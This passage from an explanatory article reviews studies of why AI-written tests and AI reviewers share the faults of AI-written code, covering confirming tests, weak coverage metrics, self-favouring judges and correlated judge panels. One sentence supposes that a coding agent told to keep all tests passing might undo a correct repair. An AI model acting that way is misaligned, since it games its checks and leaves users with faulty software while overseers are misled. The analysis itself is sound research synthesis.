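Vaughan also describes a comparison in which Claude Code and Codex left out the same security measures, even though they protected stored passwords differently. Neither agent added request limits or security headers in any session, and both accepted any password that was not empty. Claude reliably used bcrypt to protect stored passwords, while Codex alternated between PBKDF2 and scrypt.

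None of these accounts describes human developers working from the same briefs, so the omissions may not be specific to AI. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested agents on 186 real tasks in which human developers had once made security mistakes. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions to 57% of the tasks but secure ones to only 11.8%, so about four in five working solutions were insecure. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities did not solve the problem. The rate of insecure solutions may be lower in everyday work, because people had already made mistakes on all of these tasks.

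### What a shared development environment adds

An author and a tester often work in the same repository, with the same instructions and sample data. If the instructions say that prices include tax when they no longer do, both may rely on the outdated rule. In the road problem studied by Akli and colleagues, a single line of text can lead a model to the wrong method. A line in a shared instruction file could affect both the author and the tester.

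Bishop describes how an incorrect shared acceptance test caused the same fault in three separately written programs. Researchers on the Project on Diverse Software had accepted the programs as "perfect", but found the fault when they later compared them with newer programs.

The machine on which the code and tests run can also hide a fault that is already there. The UTC clock did this in the coupon example. The following cases come from reasoning about how common software works, not from recorded failures of AI-written programs:

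| Shared condition | Fault | When it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample data | The program assumes that everyone has a surname | A customer with only one name signs up |
| Library version | The program relies on how version 1 of NumPy, a Python library, displays certain numbers | The server uses version 2 |
| Operating system | The program asks for "Logo.png", but the file is "logo.png" | The program moves from a Mac with default settings to a Linux server |
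| Locale (language and region settings) | A Java program converts "ADMIN" to lower case using the machine's language | A machine set to Turkish produces "admın", with a dotless i |
| Clock | A Python program finds the date a year from today by adding one to the year | Somebody uses it on 29 February |

No study discussed here measures how often such faults get past AI-written tests. Having a different model write the tests may not help, because a correct test can still pass in the shared environment. Changing the environment can help even if the same model wrote both the code and the tests. For example, the Python program stops with an error when the clock is set to 29 February, because the following year has no such date.

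## Why do tests written by a model often confirm the fault?

A test finds a fault only if its input makes the program fail and its expected result is correct. Researchers count triggering a fault separately from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs on the test's input. It detects the fault if it also marks the faulty output as wrong.

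The coupon from the first section shows the possible outcomes. The faulty program refuses the coupon from 17:00 on 31 March, Los Angeles time, and the correct one accepts it until midnight:

| Time of the test purchase | Expected result | On the faulty program | On the correct program | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, 15 March | Accept | Passes | Passes | Fault not triggered |
| 18:00, 31 March | Accept | Fails | Passes | Fault detected |
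| 18:00, 31 March | Refuse | Passes | Fails | Fault confirmed |
| Noon, 30 March | Refuse | Fails | Fails | False alarm |

A test that confirms a fault is worse than no test. If somebody later changes the code to use Los Angeles time, the third test fails, and it looks as if the repair broke something. A coding agent told to keep all tests passing might undo the repair.

### Tests written before and after the code

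Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has seen the faulty code. They used the five models in the table below, all smaller or older than the strongest models of mid-2026. The tasks came from MBPP, BigCodeBench and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The team discarded those that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then kept the one that failed the fewest. The results therefore apply to faults that are fairly hard to find.

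The team then asked the model for tests in two ways. In the first, the model received only the task description, in a new conversation. The second imitated an ordinary coding session, with a conversation that contained the description, then the faulty program as the model's own answer, and then a request for tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

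Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. The paper reports the average difference as "11.7% more faults", but this must mean percentage points, because 11.7% more than 14% would be less than 16%. In relative terms, the tests written from the description found almost 80% more faults.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, compared with its tests from the description alone, when the faulty code was in view:

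| Model | Description and code | With step-by-step reasoning | With self-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average of the five | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

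Two of these averages are a point higher than the published ones, which are 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 11.7 for the same conversation. The 25.8 for GPT-4.1 mini may be a misprint, since 20.8 would give the published average. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion, because every model did worse under every condition and all the differences were statistically significant.

In the step-by-step condition, the model reasoned about the expected behavior before it wrote the tests. In the self-verification condition, it wrote the tests first and then answered questions meant to reveal mistakes in them. Neither method closed the gap. Asking the model to summarize the code first didn't help either, with an average loss of 15.5 points.

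Fault detection was just 1.9 points lower for models given only the code than for models given both the code and the description, and this difference was not statistically significant. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code even when they also had the description.

Konstantinou and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests or line coverage could explain why tests written from the description alone detected more faults. These tests were not more numerous. With Claude Haiku 4.5, self-verification produced 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and method.

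Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, although they detected the most. So seeing the code probably helped the models choose inputs that reached the fault, but led them to write the wrong expected results. The team did not examine the expected results directly, but the other explanations fit the data poorly.

### How faulty code gets into the expected result

Researchers had already seen this effect in older models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, tasks from three benchmarks. When the models were given only a task description, 72% of their tests had the right expected result. Adding correct code raised this to 74%, while adding incorrect code lowered it to 47%.

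The effect on finding faults was smaller. Tests written from the description alone caught 69% of the faulty programs, compared with 63% when the model also saw the faulty program and 42% when it saw only the faulty program. One good test is enough to catch a fault, so a suite can catch it even if many of its other tests are wrong. Huang and colleagues did not select faults that were hard to find, which probably explains why their detection rates are much higher than those in the 2026 study.

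In GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval, the expected result, rather than the input, was wrong in 98% of cases when the prompt included the description and incorrect code, and in 99% when it included only the description. Models therefore get expected results wrong even without code to copy, and faulty code makes the problem worse.

However, a wrong expected result does not necessarily match the fault, and a test that passes on faulty code does not necessarily confirm it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found that about 94% of the tests that passed on a buggy program also passed on the repaired one. They therefore counted only what they call misguided tests, which pass on the buggy version and fail on the repaired one.

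The study used 318 Java methods from 17 open-source projects, each in two versions, one with a real bug and one with the bug fixed. One of the methods compares two pieces of text. Java can store text in different kinds of objects, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" whichever kind holds it. The buggy version returned "false" when the kinds differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test that required "false", so fixing the bug would make the test fail.

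Across 11 models, some of them tested with and without extended reasoning, the version in the prompt had a large effect:

| Version the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that detect the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Given the buggy version, the models wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that detected it. The fixed version serves only as a comparison, because a developer who already had it would not need the tests. These percentages look small because most tests of a method never trigger its bug.

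Zhao and colleagues then measured how probable a model finds a given test after reading each version. For a test T made of |T| tokens (short pieces of text) and code C, the score is the average log probability of each token, given the code and the tokens before it:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

DeepSeek-V3 gave tests that confirm a bug an average score of −1.21 after reading the buggy code and −1.31 after reading the fixed code. If these scores are natural logarithms, the buggy code made each token about 10% more probable and a whole 50-token test about 150 times more probable. Tests that detect the bug scored lower after the buggy code than after the fixed code. Each model scored only tests from other companies' models, so a preference for its own style cannot explain the result.

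### Does it help to warn the model about bugs?

Zhao and colleagues tried telling models to look for bugs in the code, assume that they had been fixed, and then write the tests. This barely helped. It worked much better to have the model write a short description of what the method should do, remove the method's code, and generate the tests from that description. The table counts how many of the 318 methods had at least one test of each kind, averaged over the models:

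| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a test that confirms the bug | Methods with a test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 62 | 45 |
| Buggy code, with instructions to look for bugs | 66 | 54 |
| Buggy code and a description based on it | 61 | 52 |
| Only a description based on the code | 48 | 73 |
| Only a description, written after looking for bugs | 42 | 87 |
| Neither code nor description | 29 | 55 |

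Adding a description while leaving the code in view did little, just as summaries failed in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues. A description based on buggy code can also carry the bug into the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 318 descriptions after looking for bugs, and two people who read them found that 48 still contained the bug. Those 48 accounted for more than half of the methods with tests that confirmed the bug.

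Repeatedly repairing tests made the problem worse when the model could see the buggy code. When a test failed to run, Zhao and colleagues returned it to the model with the error message. After three rounds, the average model had gained 32 tests that confirmed a bug and only 18 that detected one. When it was given the description instead of the code, it gained 18 tests that confirmed a bug and 36 that detected one.

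It is unclear whether better models are less prone to this. In the Java study, reasoning models wrote a larger share of confirming tests from buggy code than other models did (4.6% compared with 2.9%). The models that wrote the most useful tests from fixed code also tended to write the most confirming tests from buggy code. A model that is good at working out what code does may write tests that match its behavior more closely, whether or not that behavior is correct. But Huang and colleagues found no strong relation between a model's coding ability and how easily faulty code misled it.

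### Why high coverage doesn't help much

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as the "yes" and "no" of an if-statement. Neither measures whether the expected results are correct. The third test in the coupon table covers the same lines as the second, although one confirms the fault and the other detects it.

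In mutation testing, which is stricter, a tool makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and counts how many of them make a test fail. This shows whether the tests check the output, but it still treats the existing program as correct. If a mutant happened to fix the fault by making the coupon last until midnight in Los Angeles, the third test would fail, and the tool would count that failure in the suite's favor.

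*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) tested all three measures on AI-written code. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, using both normal and deliberately flawed descriptions, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. The team dropped 59% of the faulty programs because they were too easy to expose, then kept the hardest fault that each model produced on each task, 6,066 in all. Fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered any of these faults.

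For each fault, the team picked AI-written tests at random, keeping only those that raised coverage, until the suite covered as much as the whole pool of tests did. They repeated this 100 times for each measure:

| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% | 1.8% |

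The choice of measure mattered little, and selecting tests by coverage was often little better than selecting them at random. Using every test in the pool raised detection to only 3% to 8%, depending on the benchmark.

Hamidi and colleagues define a triggered fault as detected whenever the test's expected result differs from the faulty output, even if the expected result is also wrong. If they applied this definition as written, the tests accepted the faulty output for about 95% of the triggered faults, either because they expected that output or because they checked too little of it to detect the difference.

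These detection rates are far below the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found, although the two studies used the same five models to produce the faults. The later study selected harder faults, so neither figure is a general rate for AI-written tests. Coverage can still show a team which parts of a program no test has run, but 95% coverage isn't evidence that the program does what the customer asked for.

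### Copied behavior or a common misreading?

A model can arrive at the faulty expected result by copying the behavior of code it has seen, or by misreading the requirement in the same way as the code's author.

A model can copy a bug from the code into its tests even if it has nothing in common with the code's author. In the Java study, human programmers wrote the bugs, and models from six companies wrote tests that confirmed them. Using a different model as the tester therefore doesn't remove the code's influence, but starting a new conversation without the code does. With a coding agent, the code also has to be inaccessible, because the agent may otherwise read it before writing the tests.

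Writing the tests in a new conversation doesn't correct a misreading that the coder and tester share. If the tester also takes the coupon's deadline to mean midnight on the server, it will expect a refusal at 18:00 local time, even without seeing the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tested poor descriptions, using MBPP descriptions that Akli and colleagues had altered in the three ways described in the previous section. Tests written from these descriptions still detected more faults than tests written with the code in view, by 14.0 percentage points when a detail was missing, 11.6 when the wording was vaguer and 10.6 when there were typing and formatting errors. For some models, these tests even detected more faults than tests written from the original descriptions, though not consistently.

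So it seems worthwhile to hide the code from the tester even if the description is imperfect. But the experiment changed only what the tester read. The faulty programs were written from the original descriptions, so the experiment does not show what happens when the code and the tests are both based on the same incomplete sentence.

The Java study has some evidence of wrong expectations that did not come from the code. When models were given neither the method's code nor a description, 1.62% of their tests confirmed the bug, compared with 3.84% when they were given the buggy code. Some of these matches may be luck. Without the code, the models had to guess what the method should do, and 43% of their tests passed on neither version. If a method can return only "true" or "false", any wrong guess about an input that triggers the bug will match the buggy result. The prompts also included other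 methods from the same class, which could have contained clues to the buggy behavior.

Hamidi and colleagues came closer to isolating a common misreading by taking the inputs that triggered each fault, hiding the faulty code, and asking a model to work out the expected result from the description. Average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5% for suites chosen by mutation testing. The best result was 28.6%, for GPT-5 mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where the suites triggered 77% of the faults. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the corrected suites detected no more than 13.6% of the faults.

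On average, these suites triggered 32% of the faults, so the corrected tests detected only about a quarter of the faults they triggered. Neither copying nor a poor choice of inputs easily explains the misses, because the code was hidden and the inputs did trigger those faults. The cause might be a shared misreading, or tests that checked too little or never ran properly. The paper does not list the expected results or identify the model that wrote the tests.

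Detection rose for the mutation suites but did not change at all for suites chosen by line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute the lack of change to their correction, which alters only the expected results and leaves the inputs alone. But this is equally true of the mutation suites, so it does not by itself explain the difference. The corrected expected results may never have reached the coverage suites, so the reported gains need confirmation.

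### What is in the missed 75%?

In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description alone missed about three-quarters of the faults. These misses can't all be counted as shared blind spots, because weak testing misses faults too. Suppose a fault shows up on one in 20 of the inputs a tester might choose. Ten randomly chosen tests would miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even if all their expected results were correct.

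The missed faults fall into several groups:

- **No test triggered the fault.** The tester may have overlooked the same case as the author, or may just have written too few tests.
- **The test expected the faulty output.** This is what a common misreading would produce, although a lucky match is possible when there are few possible outputs.
- **The test expected a different wrong output.** It fails on both programs, so Konstantinou and colleagues do not count it as detection. The tester made a mistake, but not the author's mistake.
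- **The test checked too little.** For example, it may check only that the program returns a number.

The published totals don't show how large each group is. Researchers could separate the last three groups by recording the expected result of every triggering test. For the first group, they could supply the triggering inputs, as Hamidi and colleagues did.

It would also help to know whether models miss their own faults more often than other models' faults. In a related comparison, Huang and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of a model's tests dropped when the model saw incorrect code instead of correct code. The drop averaged 17.1 percentage points for code from elsewhere and 8.5 points for the model's own code, and they concluded that models are less easily misled by their own code.

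That conclusion may be too optimistic. If a model has already misread the requirement, seeing its own faulty code will do little to mislead it further, so the drop will be small even if its tests are wrong either way. The results also varied widely across models. On HumanEval, Llama 3's drop was 76 points with other code and 31 with its own, while CodeLlama's tests were more accurate with incorrect code than with correct code in both cases.

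A better experiment would cross the authors of the code with the authors of the tests. Models A and B would each write programs from the same descriptions, and each would then test the faulty programs of both, once with the code hidden and once with it in view. The difference between the hidden and visible conditions measures the influence of the code. With the code hidden, let D(A, B) be the share of B's faults that A's tests detect. The penalty for testing one's own faults is then:

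penalty = [D(A, B) + D(B, A) − D(A, A) − D(B, B)] / 2

Suppose A detects 35% of B's faults but 20% of its own, and B detects 30% of A's faults but 25% of its own. The penalty is (35 + 30 − 20 − 25)/2, or 10 percentage points. Each model tests for both its own faults and the other's, so the result does not depend on one model being a better tester or making faults that are easier to find.

However, if both models misread a requirement in the same way, the penalty could be zero even though both miss the fault. The experiment would therefore need an outside comparison, such as human testers working from the same descriptions. It could also include planted faults that are just as hard to trigger but do not come from a misreading. If the models detect these much more often than their own and each other's faults, weak testing alone would not explain the difference.

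## How much does a second model's approval add?

Suppose a new feature has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and a second model reviews it. This reviewer misses 30% of faults and never rejects a correct feature. Out of 100 such features, it approves the 80 correct ones and six of the 20 faulty ones. Six of its 86 approvals are wrong, so its approval lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 7%.

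Now suppose the reviewer misses 80% of the faults the first model tends to make, because it shares the same tendencies. It then approves 16 faulty features along with the 80 correct ones, and the chance of a fault falls only from 20% to 17%. The reviewer may have an excellent record on other people's code, but that record is weak evidence that its approval is reliable here.

If p is the chance of a fault before the review, m the share of faults the reviewer misses and f the share of correct features it wrongly rejects, then:

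P(fault after approval) = p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

False alarms make a reviewer's approval slightly less informative and its rejections much less informative. If the reviewer in the first example also rejects a quarter of the correct features, the risk that an approved feature is faulty rises from 7% to 9%. The reviewer now rejects 14 faulty features and 20 correct ones, so most of its rejections are wrong.

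A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches faults the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently and raise no false alarms, approval from both lowers the risk of a fault to 2.2%. If the second instead misses 70% of the faults that got past the first, the risk is 5%.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested how accurately models are graded when another model's answers serve as the answer key. On Helm, they took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and compared the scores it would give with the true scores. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

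Both errors follow from how such a judge works. It gives credit for a wrong answer that matches its own, and it refuses credit for a right answer when its own is wrong:

score given − true score = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(only the judge wrong)

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 60% correctly, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those questions, the two models agree on 55% + 9% = 64% of all questions. If each model grades the other by marking matching answers correct, both score 64%, although A's actual accuracy is 80% and B's is 60%.

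A reviewer normally reads the work it is checking, so the experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to real use. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's.

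All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models earn higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

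A model may also give higher scores to answers in its own style, or that of a related model, because the wording and layout are familiar. This would raise the scores of both right and wrong answers, and rewriting an answer in another style should weaken the effect. Restyling doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, because the reviewer approves the answer for the same reason that the author gave it. A reviewer that also interprets the coupon's deadline as midnight on the server will approve the faulty code however the author formats it.

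Style cannot explain the result from Kim and colleagues, because their judges compared only the chosen options. It may explain some of the result from Goel and colleagues, since models that make similar mistakes may also write alike. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, helps to separate the effect of style from that of shared mistakes. Six models judge every wrong answer that any of them gave, without being told which model wrote it. The analysis adjusts for judges that are lenient towards all models and for mistakes that convince all judges, which isolates any extra leniency towards a model's own mistakes. The study then tests whether a model's general preference for its own output could explain that leniency.

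*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from their own family, and solutions from other families. Models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a check by a model from another family. That gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike, so a reviewer from a different company may still add little.

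### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

Some teams ask a panel of models and count the votes. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. It is derived from the variance of an average.

Give each judge a 1 for an error and a 0 for a correct answer. Suppose that these values have variance σ² for every judge, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the average over k judges contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

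Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Every vote counts in full when ρ is 0, and the whole panel is worth one vote when ρ is 1. For values in between, adding judges raises the panel's worth toward 1/ρ votes but never beyond it.

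Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. The same correlation gives these values for other panels:

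| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 21 | 2.38 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The limit of 2.56 assumes that new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones. A judge whose errors differ from the panel's could raise the limit.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces variation but does not predict how often a majority will be right. To estimate that, Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and its majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

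All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split votes, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

Some of the correlation probably comes from using people's majority answer as the answer key. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that people's errors are much less correlated, making a panel of ten people worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though the answer key favors people in this comparison.

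Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. However, the panel contained only two same-company pairs, so these results are weak evidence that the company hardly matters.

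*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger difference. The team used 21 judges to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as the color of a laptop stand. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But each family had only one model, which the team ran with three prompts, so the within-family figure measures how closely a model's errors match its own under another prompt, not how closely they match those of a different model from the same company. By the same formula, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes.

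### Does a panel beat its best member?

Scarinci and colleagues report that their panel of AI judges agreed with the reference labels on 95% of 12,726 products, while the best single judge agreed on 92.1%. Adding model families helped more than adding prompts. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

The panel's lead over the best judge is less certain than it looks. An expert checked the label only when the panel disagreed with the program that had generated the data. On the other 89% of products, the label that the panel and the program agreed on became the reference, so the panel was automatically scored as correct. An expert audited 400 of these products and found that the panel was wrong on 3%. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's true accuracy could be between 90% and 94%,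 depending on how often it was right where the panel was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Whether voting helps depends on what the vote is compared with, as it does for votes among AI-written programs. The 15 models averaged about 0.75 individually. The vote scored almost ten points higher and beat 11 of them, but it lost to the four strongest, which the weaker majority could outvote.

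At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Random guessing would do about as well, because the questions had four options and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The result is therefore no evidence that the right answers came from knowledge, although Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. It does show how much a perfect way of choosing among the answers could gain.

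The researchers also found that models grouped by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the researchers measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones, so strong models would look alike because they are usually right.

### What do reviewers miss and wrongly flag in code?

A judge that picks a label has only a few possible answers, but a code reviewer has to find the fault before it can object. Kohli warns that errors may be correlated to a different degree in code review than in labeling.

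*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why models wrongly approved code. The most common reason, accounting for 37% of the cases, was that the judge overlooked incorrect behavior. In one example, the judge approved a function that did not check for null (missing) values, even though the description given to the judge explicitly asked for the check.

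Reviewers also reject code that works. The same study traced 19% of wrong rejections to reviewers misunderstanding what the code did. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code violated its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. A reviewer told to be stricter may therefore produce more warnings without getting better at telling faulty code from correct code.

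False alarms do the most damage when the reviewer can change the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs for 116 contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to submit a final program:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Correct before review | Correct after review |
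|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Codex fixed almost two-thirds of its own failing drafts, so most of those faults were not blind spots. Claude fixed five more, though one of its repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the code. Part of the benefit therefore came from reviewing the draft again, even with the same model, and the rest may reflect Claude's greater ability at these problems.

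When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three and broke 13. In one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the prompt encouraged such rewrites, because the reviewer always had to write a program and never separately decided whether to keep the draft.

Claude's review clearly improved Codex's work, but the pair did no better than Claude writing the program alone. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while the pair solved 89.7% at $0.44. A reviewer that can solve the problem can repair a draft by solving it again, so these results do not show that Claude detected the specific faults in Codex's drafts. Review would be more clearly worthwhile where the stronger model is too expensive or slow to write everything, or where both models are equally good and make different mistakes.

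### A second review of the same errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, recorded which errors each reviewer found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts used in the study. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in new sessions.

In the first round, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found a combined 64, or 42.7%. In this comparison, all the reviewers saw the finished work but not the original request.

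The two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.4 missed 38% of the errors that Claude found but 69% of those that Claude missed, a correlation (φ) of 0.31 between their misses. If their misses had been independent, the two models together would have found about 96 errors.

Song's result supports adding GPT-5.4, but it does not show that GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82 on the same documents, and that gap could be due to chance. Claude's reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from a different company, did no better than Claude did at reviewing Claude's own work.

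GPT-5.4's advantage depended on the kind of error. In this comparison, it also saw the original request, which Claude did not:

| Planted error | Found by Claude in a new session | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| Missing handling of context | 13% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a problem | 19% | 34% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 21% |

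Both reviewers were much better at finding errors in the code than at noticing missing functionality. Adding the second model made almost no difference to how much missing functionality was found, even when it could compare the code with the request. Several coding agents left this kind of gap in the same applications.

On code alone, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% compared with 36.7%), but a smaller share of its flags matched a planted error (35.6% compared with 46.9%). Some of the unmatched flags may have pointed to real faults that nobody had planted. About 9% of the unmatched flags from the reviewers from other companies seemed to come from gaps in those models' knowledge, and most of these were false claims that a tool or feature did not exist.

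The study has several limitations as evidence about blind spots. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so they are not mistakes it made while trying to write correct work. The original output of Claude's reviews no longer exists. The program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English, which may have lowered the number of errors Claude was credited with finding.

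Song's counts, taken at face value, can replace the invented miss rates in the calculation for a feature with a 20% chance of one fault. If we ignore false alarms, Claude's approval would lower that chance to 13.5%. A second approval would lower it to 12.5% if it came from Claude, or to 9.8% if it came from GPT-5.4.

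## What makes a second check more independent?

A second check is most useful when it doesn't depend on whatever caused the original mistake. A tester that can see faulty code may copy its mistakes. The author and the checker may be similar models, work from the same unclear requirement, or run their code on the same machine. No method removes all these causes, so the right choice depends on which kind of mistake would do the most harm.

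### Hiding the code and changing the model

The easiest change is to write the tests from the requirement before the code exists, or in a new session without access to it. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, such tests detected 25% of faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. This requires an extra session and some work on the harness to block access to the code.

A tester that can't see the code also loses its hints about which inputs to try. To keep those hints, one session can read the code and propose inputs, and another can write the expected results from only those inputs and the requirement. Hamidi and colleagues used a similar arrangement to correct their tests, with modest gains. Even with the code hidden, the tester can still misread the requirement in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

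A checker from another model family can catch mistakes peculiar to the family of the model that wrote the software, but often not those that come from shared training text or the wording of the requirement. Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of company with a regression on multiple-choice results. When at least one of two models of average accuracy was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time if they came from different companies, and 27% if they came from the same one.

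The fact that a checker comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it is independent. A team can learn more by giving each candidate checker programs containing the writing model's past faults and counting how many it misses. The test should also include some correct programs to measure false alarms, which make a checker less useful.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Even if nobody knows the right output, a tester can look for faults by running two programs on the same inputs and investigating every difference. By the mid-1980s, engineers had used this method on pilot software for nuclear plant safety and on an automatic landing system. Susan Brilliant and Knight called it comparison testing and calculated how much longer a fault takes to find when both programs share it.

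Let p be the chance that a random test triggers a fault. The overlap ratio r is the share of those failures in which the other program gives the same wrong output. Only the remaining failures show up as differences, so in the worst case:

expected number of tests = 1 / [(1 − r) × p]

A tester who knew every correct output would need 1/p tests on average to find the fault. If one input in a million triggers the fault, that tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Comparing the two programs' outputs instead takes 6 million tests in the worst case if r is 0.5, and 150 million if r is 0.98. It takes fewer if the comparison also reveals the other program's fault and somebody repairs it. A computer does the comparing, so running twice as many tests is often practical, but no number of tests is enough if r is 1.

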